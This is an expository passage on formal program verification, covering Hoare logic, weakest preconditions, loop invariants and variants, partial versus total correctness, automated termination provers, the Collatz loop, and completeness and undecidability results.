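He used the calculation to derive programs as well as to check them. Suppose a program must set m to the larger of x and y. The postcondition is that m ≥ x, m ≥ y, and either m = x or m = y. The command m := x might establish this, so he computed its weakest precondition by substituting x for m in the postcondition. That gives x ≥ x, x ≥ y, and either x = x or x = y, which simplifies to x ≥ y. So m := x works exactly when x ≥ y, and by the same reasoning m := y works exactly when y ≥ x. At least one of these conditions always holds, so a conditional that runs each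 command only under its own condition solves the problem.

For a loop, Dijkstra defined a series of conditions H₀, H₁, H₂, …, where Hₖ is true of the states from which the loop finishes within k passes and makes Q true. The weakest precondition of the loop is that some Hₖ holds. In the division program, H₀ is x = r + y × q and r < y. Going back through the body once gives H₁, which has the same equation but r < 2 × y, and in general Hₖ has r < (k + 1) × y. For non-negative variables, some k satisfies this inequality exactly when y > 0. The weakest precondition of the loop is therefore x = r + y × q and y > 0. Going back through the two opening assignments leaves only y > 0 as the weakest precondition of the whole program.

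We could derive the invariant here, rather than having to supply it, only because the pattern in the Hₖ was easy to see. A computer that calculates the Hₖ one at a time never reaches the end of the series. For programs on whole numbers, logicians have a general way to write "some Hₖ holds" as a single formula. Apt and Olderog call the resulting formulas unnatural and consider them overkill as invariants.

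### From annotated code to a solver

Verification tools mostly avoid the infinite series by asking the programmer for the invariant. The tool takes the invariant I as the precondition of the loop. It then issues two verification conditions: I ∧ b must imply the precondition that the body needs in order to re-establish I, and I ∧ ¬b must imply whatever the program needs after the loop. A further condition requires that the program's own precondition imply the one computed for its first command. The division program, with its single loop, gives three formulas for partial correctness:

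1. true ⇒ x = x + y × 0
2. x = r + y × q ∧ y ≤ r ⇒ x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1)
3. x = r + y × q ∧ ¬(y ≤ r) ⇒ x = r + y × q ∧ r < y

Formulas 1 and 2 are lines 1 and 6 of Hoare's proof, and formula 3 is immediate. None of them contains a command, so a solver that has no rules for programs can try to prove them. If a formula is false, the solver may find a counterexample, such as x = 17 and y = 5 for the invariant r = x − q. If the solver reaches no answer, the programmer can add hints or an expert can prove the formula interactively, as the course notes *Program Derivation* describe.

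Apt and Olderog mention a small verifier of this kind from 1988, written in LISP, which confirmed Hoare's division proof. Dafny is a present-day language with a verifier built in. The division program in Dafny looks like this:

```
method Divide(x: int, y: int) returns (r: int, q: int)
  requires x >= 0 && y > 0
  ensures x == r + y * q && 0 <= r < y
{
  r := x; q := 0;
  while y <= r
    invariant x == r + y * q && 0 <= r
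  { r := r - y; q := q + 1; }
}
```

In Dafny, "requires" introduces the precondition and "ensures" introduces the postcondition. Dafny translates the program into a simpler language for a tool called Boogie, which uses weakest preconditions to compute the verification conditions and passes them to a solver, normally Z3. Verus does similar work for Rust programs.

### The part that needs invention

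Dijkstra wanted to know which parts of programming were formal routine and which needed "invention". He concluded that designing a conditional was reasonably straightforward, but that a loop required someone to invent an invariant and a variant, the decreasing quantity that proves termination. Similarly, in Dafny the programmer writes the specification and the invariants, and the software does the substitutions and most of the logic.

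No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop, but people and programs can guess. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes an early experiment in which GPT-3.5, given up to five attempts per program, found valid invariants for 75 of 106 C programs. With these invariants, the verifier Frama-C could complete the proof for only 22 programs, and another verifier, CPAchecker, for 36. Many of the invariants were probably too weak, like r ≤ x above. The paper's own system produced correct invariants for every program in its Dafny test set, which includes programs with arrays and nested loops.

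*Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that verifiers based on language models had no significant advantage over the best symbolic tools, which use older, logical methods to search for invariants. Language models have improved quickly since, so the comparison may be out of date.

A bad guess at an invariant only wastes time, because it produces a verification condition that is false or that the solver cannot prove. The verifier does not catch a wrong specification in the same way, because it only checks whether the program meets the specification.

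### What Hoare expected of the method

Hoare presented program proving as a way to save money. He wrote that testing often took more than half the time of a programming project, and that removing errors accounted for two thirds or more of the project's cost when machine time was realistically priced. Errors found after delivery could cost even more. His worst examples were "a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building, a crashed aeroplane, or a world war".

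He also expected that a subroutine's precondition and postcondition would document it, and that proofs about other programs could use them as a lemma. Anyone could then replace the subroutine with another that met the same specification, without redoing those proofs. Programs would also be easier to move between computers, since a proof would show which properties of the machine a program relied on.

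His main example of such a property was overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for the machine. He illustrated three treatments of it on a tiny machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Treatment | 2 + 3 | 2 × 3 | Largest number + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: the program never completes the operation | no result | no result | does not exist |
| Firm boundary: the result is the largest number | 3 | 3 | the largest number |
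| Modulo: the result wraps round | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Hoare based the division proof on nine axioms of arithmetic, such as x + y = y + x, which hold under all three treatments of overflow, so the proof is valid on any of these machines. But the equation in the postcondition then refers to the machine's own arithmetic, and a wrong answer can satisfy it. On the modulo machine, 1 + 2 × 3 wraps around to 3, so a program that divided 3 by 2 and returned quotient 3 and remainder 1 would satisfy the postcondition. Reading assertions in ordinary arithmetic avoids this, but someone must then prove that no operation overflows.

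A programmer who needs a particular treatment of overflow can add the corresponding axiom, which Hoare wanted stated in the program's preconditions. He claimed that trying to prove a program from the common axioms would always reveal a hidden dependence on the machine, but a proof of partial correctness can leave one hidden. For example, Dijkstra's faster division program runs forever on some large inputs when numbers wrap round, and a run that never ends satisfies every triple.

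Hoare acknowledged that his rules could not prove termination. He thought that, apart from proving the absence of infinite loops, it was probably better to prove conditional correctness and let the machine warn when it ran out of space or time. He also left out fractions, arrays, subroutines, recursion and parallel execution, but thought they would not be very hard to add if the language stayed simple. He expected real difficulty with jumps, pointers and one way of passing parameters. Within three years he and his colleagues had published rules for recursive procedures, jumps and some parallel programs.

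Parallel programs turned out to be harder to verify than Hoare had expected, partly because a triple describes only the beginning and end of a run. Cousot gives the example {x = a} C {x = a}. C may change x and later restore it, which is harmless if C runs alone. But if another program sets x to 1 while C is running, we cannot tell from the triple alone whether x will be 1 when both have finished.

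Hoare's most ambitious proposal was to define a programming language by axioms and rules that every implementation would have to satisfy. The definition could leave matters such as overflow open, and each implementer would settle them by choosing a further axiom. He and Niklaus Wirth published such a definition for most of Pascal in 1973, and others published one for the language Euclid in 1978. Neither definition came with a proof that its rules were sound, and one of the Euclid rules for procedures later turned out to be unsound.

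## Partial and total correctness

Hoare's rules leave termination open, so a program that never finishes can satisfy any specification written as a triple. For this reason computer scientists distinguish two notions of correctness. Both concern the runs of a program C that start in a state satisfying the precondition P. Such a run can end in three ways, or rather two, since it may not end at all:

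| What the run does | Partial correctness, {P} C {Q} | Total correctness, [P] C [Q] |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes with Q true | allowed | allowed |
| Finishes with Q false | forbidden | forbidden |
| Never finishes | allowed | forbidden |

Total correctness is partial correctness plus termination. [P] C [true] means only that every run of C from a state satisfying P terminates, because every final state satisfies "true". So [P] C [Q] holds exactly when {P} C {Q} and [P] C [true] both hold, and one can prove the two separately.

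### Programs that never finish

When y = 0, the division program runs forever, but the triple that Hoare proved is still true. If x is 17, for example, r stays at 17 while q grows without end. The invariant x = r + y × q holds after every pass. The condition r < y never holds, but the triple requires it only if the loop ends.

Hoare's rules can even prove that the division program C runs forever when y = 0. The condition y = 0 is an invariant of the loop, so the while rule gives y = 0 and r < y at the end, which is a contradiction because the variables in Hoare's version are non-negative. This makes {y = 0} C {false} a theorem. No state satisfies "false", so no run from y = 0 can finish. The rules for partial correctness can therefore prove that a program fails to terminate, but not that it terminates.

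The loop "while true do skip" never terminates, so it satisfies every partial-correctness triple. The while rule gives it the postcondition true ∧ ¬true, a contradiction that implies any Q. The loop is therefore partially correct for any specification, including those of a sorting program, a compiler, or a problem that has no solution.

Nobody would mistake that loop for a sorting program, but the same thing can happen less visibly. *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* (2025) uses the example

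```
while x > 0 do x := x − 2
```

with the precondition that x is even and not negative, and the postcondition x = 0. If we drop the word "even", the triple becomes false, because a run from 7 finishes at −1. Suppose a programmer then changes the test to x ≠ 0. A run from 7 now passes from 1 to −1 and goes on forever. The loop can end only when x is 0, so it is partially correct for every starting value, with no precondition at all. The change made partial correctness trivial to prove, and turned a wrong answer into no answer.

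### The loop rule with a variant

In Hoare's small language only a while loop can run forever, so only the while rule needs to change. The new rule adds a variant, a quantity t that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. With whole numbers the rule is:

- From I ∧ b ⇒ t ≥ 0
- and [I ∧ b ∧ t = n] C [I ∧ t < n]
- conclude [I] while b do C [I ∧ ¬b].

The logical variable n records the value of t at the start of a pass. If t starts at 100, the loop can make at most 101 passes, because t would be negative before a 102nd.

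The values of t can come from any set, numeric or not, whose order is well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence. The non-negative integers are well-founded, but the integers as a whole are not, because 0, −1, −2, … descends forever. The positive fractions are not well-founded either, because of 1, ½, ¼, …. Pairs of non-negative integers are well-founded when ordered by their first element and then by their second, and so are the ordinals in Turing's 1949 proof.

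For the division program, we can take r as the variant and add y > 0 to the invariant, which becomes x = r + y × q, r ≥ 0 and y > 0. The proof of partial correctness already covers the equation and r ≥ 0, and y > 0 stays true because no pass changes y. It remains to show that r is never negative and that each pass decreases it. The first holds because the invariant includes r ≥ 0. The second holds because if r = n at the start of a pass, the new r is n − y, which is less than n since y > 0.

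This proves [x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0] C [x = r + y × q ∧ 0 ≤ r < y], the full specification of division. The proof needs y > 0 only to show that n − y is less than n. If the precondition omits y > 0, a solver that tries to prove this inequality can return y = 0 as a counterexample, which reveals the omission. The partial correctness proof would not reveal it, because that proof does not use y > 0.

Deleting the variant from a total-correctness proof leaves a partial-correctness proof, as *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* points out. *A Hoare logic for the coinductive trace-based big-step semantics of While* (2014) includes a different form of the rule, which merges the variant into the invariant. It replaces I and t with a series of assertions J(0), J(1), J(2) and so on, and each pass through the loop must lead from J(n) to some J(k) with k less than n. For the division program, J(n) can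 be x = r + y × q and r < (n + 1) × y. These are the same conditions that Dijkstra's weakest-precondition calculation produced.

### Manna and Pnueli's rules

*Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1973) presented an early system for proving partial correctness and termination together. Its formulas have the form ⟨p(x) | B | q(x, x′)⟩, where x stands for the values of the variables before program B runs and x′ for the values afterwards. The formula means that B terminates from every x satisfying p, and that q then holds between x and x′. The postcondition can refer to the original values even if the program overwrites them. A specification of division can therefore exclude a program that replaces its inputs with 0 and 1 and divides those instead.

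To use their rule for "while t do B", one needs a function u from states into a well-founded set, and must show four things:

1. If p and t are true, one pass of B terminates and establishes q between the old and new states. It also either lowers u or makes t false.
2. If q holds after a pass and t is still true, then p is true again, so another pass can follow.
3. The relation q is transitive: if it holds from x to x′ and from x′ to x″, it holds from x to x″.
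4. If p is true and t is false at the start, q holds between the state and itself, since the loop does nothing.

The relation q serves as an invariant. For the division loop with a fixed positive y, it can be the relation that r + y × q (where q is the program's quotient variable) has the same value before and after. One pass preserves this value, so any number of passes does too. The function u need not decrease on the last pass, because no further pass depends on it.

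Manna and Pnueli's first example finds the greatest common divisor of two positive integers:

```
while x₁ ≠ x₂ do
  (while x₁ > x₂ do x₁ := x₁ − x₂;
   while x₂ > x₁ do x₂ := x₂ − x₁)
```

The termination proof uses the sum x₁ + x₂ as the decreasing quantity for all three loops. Each pass of an inner loop subtracts a positive number, so the sum falls. The outer loop needs a further argument because either inner loop may do nothing. If x₁ is larger at the start of an outer pass, the first inner loop subtracts at least once, and the second cannot raise the sum. If x₂ is larger, the first inner loop does nothing and the second subtracts at least once. The outer test excludes x₁ = x₂, so the sum falls on every outer pass. Starting from 12 and 18, the sum goes from 30 to 18 to 12, and the program stops with both variables at 6.

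This argument proves that the program terminates with x₁ = x₂, but not that their common value is the greatest common divisor of the inputs. Proving the latter requires showing that subtracting one number from the other leaves their greatest common divisor unchanged. Manna and Pnueli observed that this second proof need not deal with termination again. If a total-correctness formula and a partial-correctness triple have the same precondition and program, one may combine their postconditions into a single total-correctness formula. Manna and Pnueli's rules can prove everything at once, but it is often convenient to prove termination first and add the rest later.

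### Automatic termination provers

A termination prover is a program that automatically searches for variants, known in this field as ranking functions. It usually starts from a template with unknown coefficients, such as a × r + b × q + c for the division loop. It then uses a solver to find values of a, b and c that make the expression positive before every pass and at least 1 lower after it. Here a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 work, provided that the prover can use the fact that y > 0.

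Lommen, Meyer and Giesl (2026), in *KoAT*, describe a prover that extends this method in two ways. KoAT works on programs with integer variables and uses Z3 as its solver. It first infers simple invariants, then looks for linear ranking functions, and if no single one works, it tries a sequence of them for successive phases of the loop. A small loop shows the idea:

```
while x > 0 do (x := x + y; y := y − 1)
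```

If x starts at 1 and y at 2, x then takes the values 3, 4, 4, 3, 1 and −2. Because x rises at first, it is not a ranking function on its own. But y falls on every pass, and once y is negative, x falls too. In KoAT's method, y + 1 can serve as the ranking function for the first phase and x for the second.

Even this does not work for some loops. Lommen and colleagues give the example of a loop that runs while x₂ > x₃ > 0 and on each pass doubles x₂ and triples x₃. Starting from 5 and 1, the pair becomes 10 and 3, then 20 and 9, 40 and 27, and 80 and 81. Both variables grow, and the gap between them widens before it closes. For such loops KoAT computes the values after n passes directly, in this case 2ⁿ × x₂ and 3ⁿ × x₃. Because 3ⁿ outgrows 2ⁿ, the test must eventually fail. The method applies when no variable depends on itself through a cycle of other variables, and no variable appears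 in a power or product in its own update. Of 1,511 loops with polynomial arithmetic from a standard collection, only 26 violated the first condition.

KoAT proved termination for 635 of 1,222 benchmark programs, in an average of 1.96 seconds per success. The next best results were 632 for iRankFinder and 627 for VeryMax. Another tool, LoAT, proved that 522 of the programs run forever on some input, so KoAT succeeded on 635 of at most 700 programs for which a termination proof was possible. KoAT cannot prove non-termination. T2, which attempts both kinds of proof, settled the most programs overall, 1,028.

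A tool may try to prove that a program can run forever by looking for a state that recurs, since a deterministic program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself endlessly. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) found this method effective on C programs. In the paper's comparison, the strongest tool at proving termination was UAutomizer, which constructs ranking functions. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested language models on similar programs. A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to describe the infinite run, and UAutomizer then checked this description.

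The termination category of SV-COMP (2026), an annual competition for software verifiers, had 2,146 C programs. PROTON won with 3,368 of 3,734 points, followed by UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE, which uses KoAT and LoAT, with 2,077. But Lommen and colleagues caution that data-driven tools like PROTON can in general give unsound results. They cite an earlier version of PROTON, in which a fine-tuned language model proposed the ranking functions. Guessing a ranking function is safe if a sound method then proves that the function decreases on every pass through the loop, so soundness depends on how a tool checks its guesses. Traditional provers have faults too. *termCOMP ’26*, Frohn's (2026) slides for the 2026 Termination Competition, lists a faulty termination proof by AProVE.

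Good results on benchmarks have led to little practical use. *Non-Termination Proving* (2025) reports that the developers of AProVE and a similar tool, DynamiTe, confirmed that nobody had ever deployed these tools on a real-world program.

### Termination and running time

A proof of termination shows that a run takes finitely many steps, but there may be far more steps than anyone can wait for. The division program is totally correct for every positive y, but it can take centuries to divide a large 64-bit number by 1.

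The variant often bounds the number of passes. In the division program, r starts at x and falls by at least 1 on each pass, so the loop makes at most x passes. That bound is exact when y is 1 and very loose when y is large. If the variant is a pair, it may give no bound, because the second number can jump to any value whenever the first falls.

Finding good bounds automatically is a separate task that also requires KoAT to track how large each variable can become. If the doubling and tripling loop sits inside an outer loop that runs x₁ times and each time sets x₂ to at most x₁, KoAT bounds the total number of inner passes by x₁ × (log₂ x₁ + 2). On a different set of 838 programs, it found a finite bound for 548, and for 402 of those the bound grew no faster than the largest input. These bounds count steps, so converting them to seconds requires knowing how long each step takes on a particular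 machine.

### The Collatz loop

For some programs partial correctness is obvious and termination is the whole problem. The best-known example starts with any positive integer n:

```
while n ≠ 1 do
  if n is even then n := n / 2 else n := 3 × n + 1
```

Starting from 17, the program goes through 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and reaches 1 after twelve passes. Partial correctness is trivial to prove with the invariant "true", because the loop ends only when n is 1, which is the postcondition. Proving total correctness, however, means proving the Collatz conjecture, that every positive integer eventually reaches 1. Mathematicians have failed to prove it for nearly ninety years.

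The Collatz conjecture was still open in late 2026. According to David Barina's project page, *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, his distributed search had confirmed it for every number below about 2⁷¹ by November. A September 2026 paper by Lech Mazur proves that a positive fraction of all numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln n steps. The proof was checked in Lean and is on ProofAtlas, a platform where AI agents work on mathematics. The numbers it leaves out include some small ones, such as 27, which takes 111 steps when the formula gives 34, and may include large ones. A supposed disproof that Lean accepted in July was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, as de Moura explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

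The obvious variant, n itself, fails because n can increase, as when 17 becomes 52. If the conjecture is true, the number of remaining passes is a variant, since it falls by exactly 1 each time. The same is true of any deterministic loop that terminates. But to use this number in a proof, we must first show that it is finite, which is what the conjecture claims. A useful variant has to be something we can define and reason about without already knowing that the loop ends.

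Yolcu, Aaronson and Heule (2021), in *An Automated Approach to the Collatz Conjecture*, tried to prove the conjecture with an automated termination prover. They encoded the Collatz loop as a set of rules for rewriting strings of symbols, and proved that the rewriting always stops if and only if the conjecture is true. Their prover looks for a function to assign to each symbol so that every rewrite lowers the value of the string. For example, suppose a rule replaces "ab" with "ba", where a means "square the number" and b means "add 1". Applying the rightmost symbol first, "ab" gives (x + 1)² and "ba" gives x² + 1, which is smaller for every positive x, so the rule cannot apply forever. For the Collatz rules, the prover used matrices instead of these simple functions. It proved several weakened versions of the conjecture, but not the conjecture itself.

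The difficulty may have a deeper reason. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle every case of a generalized Collatz problem, which is related to the halting problem. This doesn't rule out a proof for the loop above.

### Crashes and exhausted memory

On a 64-bit machine where numbers wrap around, the Collatz loop fails to terminate for some inputs, such as n = 6,148,914,691,236,517,205. This number is odd, and 3 × n + 1 is exactly 2⁶⁴. In ordinary arithmetic, the program would then halve this number repeatedly until it reached 1. The machine instead stores 2⁶⁴ as 0, which is even, so the program keeps halving 0 forever, although it is still partially correct.

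Other machines stop with an error when a number grows too large, and authors differ over how to count such a run. Hoare treated it as a failure to terminate, along with infinite loops and runs that exceed the available storage or a time limit. On this reading, a program that always crashes is partially correct for every specification, just like "while true do skip". Cousot makes the absence of run-time errors a separate requirement of total correctness, alongside partial correctness, termination and the absence of deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. Manna and Pnueli assumed that the basic operations in an assignment always succeed, so their rules don't cover a division by zero inside an expression.

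A proof that rules out wrong results but allows crashes is worth having for a payroll program. If the program stops with a warning, someone can repair it and run it again, which is far better than paying the wrong amounts. The same kind of proof would be worth much less for the software that controls a car's brakes.

Most proofs of total correctness assume a machine with unlimited memory, which is easy to forget. For example, a function can add up the numbers from 1 to n by calling itself for n − 1 and adding n to the result. Using n as the variant proves that the function terminates. But each unfinished call occupies some memory, so for a large enough n the program will run out of memory and crash. The programmer must therefore establish a memory bound separately.

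### Programs with many possible runs

A nondeterministic program can have several runs from the same initial state, for example because it makes random choices or because its parallel parts can take turns in different orders. Total correctness requires every run to finish with the right result. Suppose a program chooses between "x := 1" and "while true do skip". It is partially correct for the postcondition x = 1, because the only run that finishes sets x to 1. It isn't totally correct, because the other run never finishes, though a tester might run the program many times without triggering the infinite loop.

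Nondeterminism is also where whole-number variants can stop being enough. In this program x and y are never negative:

```
while x > 0 or y > 0 do
  if y > 0 then y := y − 1
  else (x := x − 1; y := any whole number)
```

Every run ends, because each pass lowers the pair (x, y) in lexicographic order. But no variant with whole-number values exists. Suppose one had the value k when x = 1 and y = 0. The next pass may set y to a number larger than k, and the loop then makes more than k further passes, although the variant can decrease at most k times. For the same reason, Dijkstra's conditions Hₖ, each of which requires the loop to finish within k passes, would all be false in that state. His language avoids the problem by allowing only finitely many choices at each step.

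Parallel programs raise a further difficulty in proving termination. One part of a program may wait in a loop until another part sets a flag. If the second part never runs, the first waits forever. Programmers usually assume fairness, which means that every part that is ready to run eventually runs. The program terminates under that assumption, but an ordinary variant cannot prove this. The waiting loop can repeat any number of times without changing the state, so no function of the state decreases on each pass. Cousot describes this as a failure of Floyd's method and presents other methods that deal with fairness.

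### Programs that should never stop

Web servers, operating systems, and traffic light controllers are meant to run until someone switches them off. Partial correctness holds trivially for such a program because it never finishes, and total correctness fails for the same reason, even though this is intended. Hoare triples can still describe a web server's code for handling a single request, which should finish. For the program as a whole, people state properties of its infinite run.

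A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, for example that two crossing roads never have green lights at the same time. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every waiting car eventually gets a green light. Partial correctness is a safety property because it requires that the program never finish with a wrong result. Termination is a liveness property, and total correctness requires both.

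A controller that keeps every light red forever satisfies the safety property, much as "while true do skip" satisfies every triple. The specification of a system that runs continuously therefore usually needs a liveness property too. In 1977, Pnueli proposed writing such specifications in temporal logic, which adds the operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The requirement that waiting cars eventually get a green light is then written □(waiting ⇒ ◇green).

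The methods for proving loops correct also work for safety and liveness. To prove safety, one finds an invariant that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that excludes the bad event. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps falling until the good event happens. For example, if a server answers requests in order of arrival and always finishes handling each one, a request's place in the queue is such a quantity.

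A recording of the traffic lights can prove that the controller broke the safety property, by showing both lights green at once. No recording, however long, can prove that it broke the liveness property, because the green light might still come a second later. For the same reason, a proof of liveness puts no limit on how long a driver waits. A requirement that every car get a green light within two minutes is a safety property, because a recording of 121 seconds can show a violation. Proving it requires a bound on the number of steps, such as KoAT computes for loops, and a limit on how long the hardware takes for each step.

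## What a program logic can prove in principle

Nobody has proved that the Collatz loop always ends, and automatic provers give up on many simpler loops. Such failures raise the question of how much of the difficulty lies in the rules of the logic. The answer depends on three properties that people often confuse:

| Property | Meaning | Do Hoare's rules have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Every triple that the rules prove is true | Yes |
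| Completeness | The rules prove every true triple | Only under two conditions, one of which no computer can meet for ordinary arithmetic |
| Decidability | An algorithm can tell of every triple whether it is true | No |

### Soundness

Hoare's rules need a soundness proof because Gordon's faulty rules for counting loops looked just as obviously right. Such a proof needs a definition of what programs do that doesn't depend on the rules. Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, gave one for a small language based on Algol. The definition is a function that takes a command and an initial state and returns the sequence of states that follows. If the sequence is finite, its last member is the final state.

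The proof of soundness is an induction on the structure of the program, showing that the axioms are true and that each rule leads from true premises to a true conclusion. In Cousot's proof, most cases take only a line or two. For example, if C₁; C₂ starts in a state satisfying P and finishes, then by the first premise C₁ left a state satisfying R, and by the second premise the final state satisfies Q. The while rule needs a second induction, on the number of passes through the loop, to show that the invariant I is still true when the loop stops.

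Procedures are much harder. Cook wrote that the rules for calling them "often (in fact usually) have technical bugs when stated in the literature", and he had found some in earlier versions of his own paper. In 1990 Pierre America and Frank de Boer showed that one set of rules for total correctness could prove that a procedure p terminates when its whole body is "p; p", although p calls itself forever. The rules used a counter n for the depth of recursion. One had to assume that p finishes when n > 0 and prove that its body finishes for the next value of n. But another rule let one weaken "n > 0" to "some number is greater than 0", which is always true. The assumption then covered every call of p, including those whose termination was in question. Treating n as a constant throughout the proof fixed the problem.

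Proof systems for languages without procedures can also contain mistakes. Hoffman describes a published proof system for while programs that was unsound because of an oversight. Once corrected, it was still incomplete because of another mistake.

### Why no checkable system is complete

Hoare's rules alone cannot prove even {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. The assignment axiom reduces this triple to 0 ≠ 1, but the rules include no axioms for arithmetic. Adding them helps, but Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, checkable set of axioms for addition and multiplication leaves some true statements unproved. As Winskel explains in the textbook chapter *Completeness of the Hoare rules*, some true triples therefore remain unprovable too.

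A more direct argument uses the triple {true} C {false}, which is true exactly when C never halts, whatever state it starts in. Suppose that a sound system proved every true triple and that a computer could check its proofs. The computer could then check every finite text in order of length and list the triples proved. If C never halts from any state, {true} C {false} would eventually appear in the list. To find out whether a program halts on a particular input, one could add commands at the start that set its variables to that input, then run the resulting program C while generating the list, until either C halted or {true} C {false} appeared. This procedure would solve the halting problem. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no such proof system exists.

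Cousot gives a short proof of their result, following Hoare and Allison. Suppose halts(F, D) always reports correctly whether F, a function that returns true or false, finishes when its input is the text D. Since a function is itself a text, we can define

```
c(F) = if halts(F, F) then not F(F) else true
```

The function c always finishes, because it runs F on F's own text only after using "halts" to check that this run will end. So halts(c, c) is true, and c(c) must return the opposite of c(c), which is a contradiction.

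The gap remains even where Gödel's theorem does not apply. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication are decidable. Cook pointed out that the argument from halting still applies to programs over this simpler arithmetic, because their loops can multiply by repeated addition.

False triples are easier to find than true ones. If a computer can evaluate P and Q, it can run C on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and any violation will eventually appear. Unlimited testing would therefore find every false triple of this kind, but no mechanical method can list all the true ones, which makes Dijkstra's remark about testing precise.

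One can write down a true triple that a given system cannot prove. For example, let C be a program that searches through all the proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The partial-correctness triple {true} C {false} means that C never halts. If the axioms are consistent, this triple is true, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove it. Set theory, a stronger system, can. Every sound system leaves some true triples unproved, but any true triple can be proved in some sound system, since one could always add it as an axiom.

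### Relative completeness

Cook wanted to know whether the rules for commands were themselves missing anything, apart from the limits of arithmetic. He proved that they were not. His theorem is that the rules prove every true triple if two conditions hold:

1. An oracle supplies every true statement about the data, for use in the rule of consequence.
2. For every program C and precondition P, the assertion language has a formula for the final states that C can reach from states satisfying P. Logicians then call the language expressive.

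The proof is another induction on the structure of the program. The hard case is the loop, which needs an invariant. Cousot uses an invariant I that works for every true triple. Let I be true of exactly the states from which the loop either runs forever or finishes with Q true. P implies I because the triple is true. If I and the loop condition b are true, one pass through the loop leads to another state where I is true. If I is true and b is false, the loop ends at once, so Q must already be true.

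For the division loop with non-negative variables, this recipe gives "y = 0 or x = r + y × q". The first condition covers the states from which the loop runs forever, and the second is Hoare's invariant.

An oracle is no help if the language cannot express the invariant. Cousot considers a language whose only operations on whole numbers are adding 1 and subtracting 1, and a loop that moves a number from x to y:

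```
while x ≠ 0 do (x := x − 1; y := y + 1)
```

Suppose a loop subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y until x is 0. If x starts at a and y at 0, then y ends at a. The only invariant that proves this is x + y = a, but the assertion language has no plus sign and cannot define addition. Any formula in it about a single number v is true of only finitely many numbers or false of only finitely many. If the language could define addition, the formula "v = k + k for some k" would pick out the even numbers, but infinitely many numbers are even and infinitely many are odd. An algorithm can decide every statement in this language, so the proof fails only because the language cannot express the invariant. If we add a plus sign, the same problem arises for programs that multiply. With both addition and multiplication, the language is expressive enough to state the invariants needed, because one number can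 encode a program's whole run.

*Recursive assertions are not enough* shows that, even in an expressive language, some proofs need invariants that a computer cannot evaluate. A programmer therefore cannot count on testing an invariant by adding a check to the loop.

Cook published a correction to his theorem in 1981. In his original definition of the language, a new local variable could reuse the storage of an old one without clearing it. If one block set its local variable to 1 and ended, the next block's local variable also started at 1. Triples that relied on this were true by his definition, but the rules could not prove them. One of his two repairs gave every new variable a fixed initial value.

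Hoare logic has all the rules for commands that it needs to prove true triples about simple sequential programs. Someone still has to find the invariants and prove the facts about the data, and no algorithm can decide whether every statement of ordinary arithmetic is true.

### Languages with no complete system

Some languages have no complete system even in Cook's sense, as Clarke (1979) proved in *Programming language constructs for which it is impossible to obtain good Hoare axiom systems*. His result applies to any language that combines five features, all of which Algol 60 and Pascal have:

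- procedures that take other procedures as parameters
- recursion
- static scope, which means that a name inside a procedure refers to whatever it meant where the programmer declared the procedure
- global variables inside procedures
- procedures declared inside other procedures

Clarke's 1977 conference version gives the proof. Suppose each variable can hold only two values. A computer can then check any assertion by trying all the values, and a formula can describe any set of states by listing them. Both conditions for relative completeness hold, and an ordinary algorithm can replace the oracle. A complete system would therefore let a computer list all programs that never halt, which would make halting decidable for programs on this data.

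Halting is decidable for while programs on such data. It remains decidable with ordinary recursion, which adds an unlimited stack of unfinished calls but gives the program access only to the top. A program with all five features, however, can pass an inner procedure along a chain of calls and later use it to reach variables deep in the stack. Clarke used this to simulate a machine with an unlimited queue, and no algorithm can decide whether such machines halt.

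Clarke claimed that removing any one of the five features would make a complete system possible. His argument for the case without global variables was wrong. In 1989 he, Steven German and Joseph Halpern gave a system for that case in a paper of more than 90 pages.

He found a similar obstacle in languages that combine recursion with coroutines, which are routines that repeatedly hand control to each other. He thought assertions about the stack might remove the obstacle. But recursion is meant to spare programmers the details of the stack, and he asked why, if proofs had to mention those details anyway, programmers shouldn't replace the recursion with stack operations.

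The theorem matters most to language designers. It does not prevent anyone from proving a particular Pascal program correct, even one that uses all five features.

### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it terminates. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this result to almost every specification. If a property depends only on the results a program computes from its inputs, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

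An algorithm that decided total correctness, even for the division specification alone, would solve the halting problem. For any program C and an input for it, we can write a new program that runs C on that input, using separate variables, and then divides x by y. The new program is totally correct exactly when C halts on that input. The same holds for deciding partial correctness. If the new program instead runs C and then sets r to −1, which is a wrong remainder, it is partially correct exactly when C never halts on that input.

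Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the program text, such as whether it contains a loop. It also does not cover whether a program halts within a thousand steps on a given input, which one can decide by running the program for that many steps.

### "Verification is undecidable, so it cannot work"

This argument starts from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every program with unlimited memory and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. But the argument also needs premises that do not follow from the theorems.

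Undecidability is a property of an infinite set of questions, so it does not imply that any particular program is impossible to verify. The theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about all programs. For a single program and specification, the answer is either yes or no, and one of two trivial algorithms prints it. A fixed proof system does have particular gaps, as the search through Peano arithmetic shows, but one can move to a stronger system.

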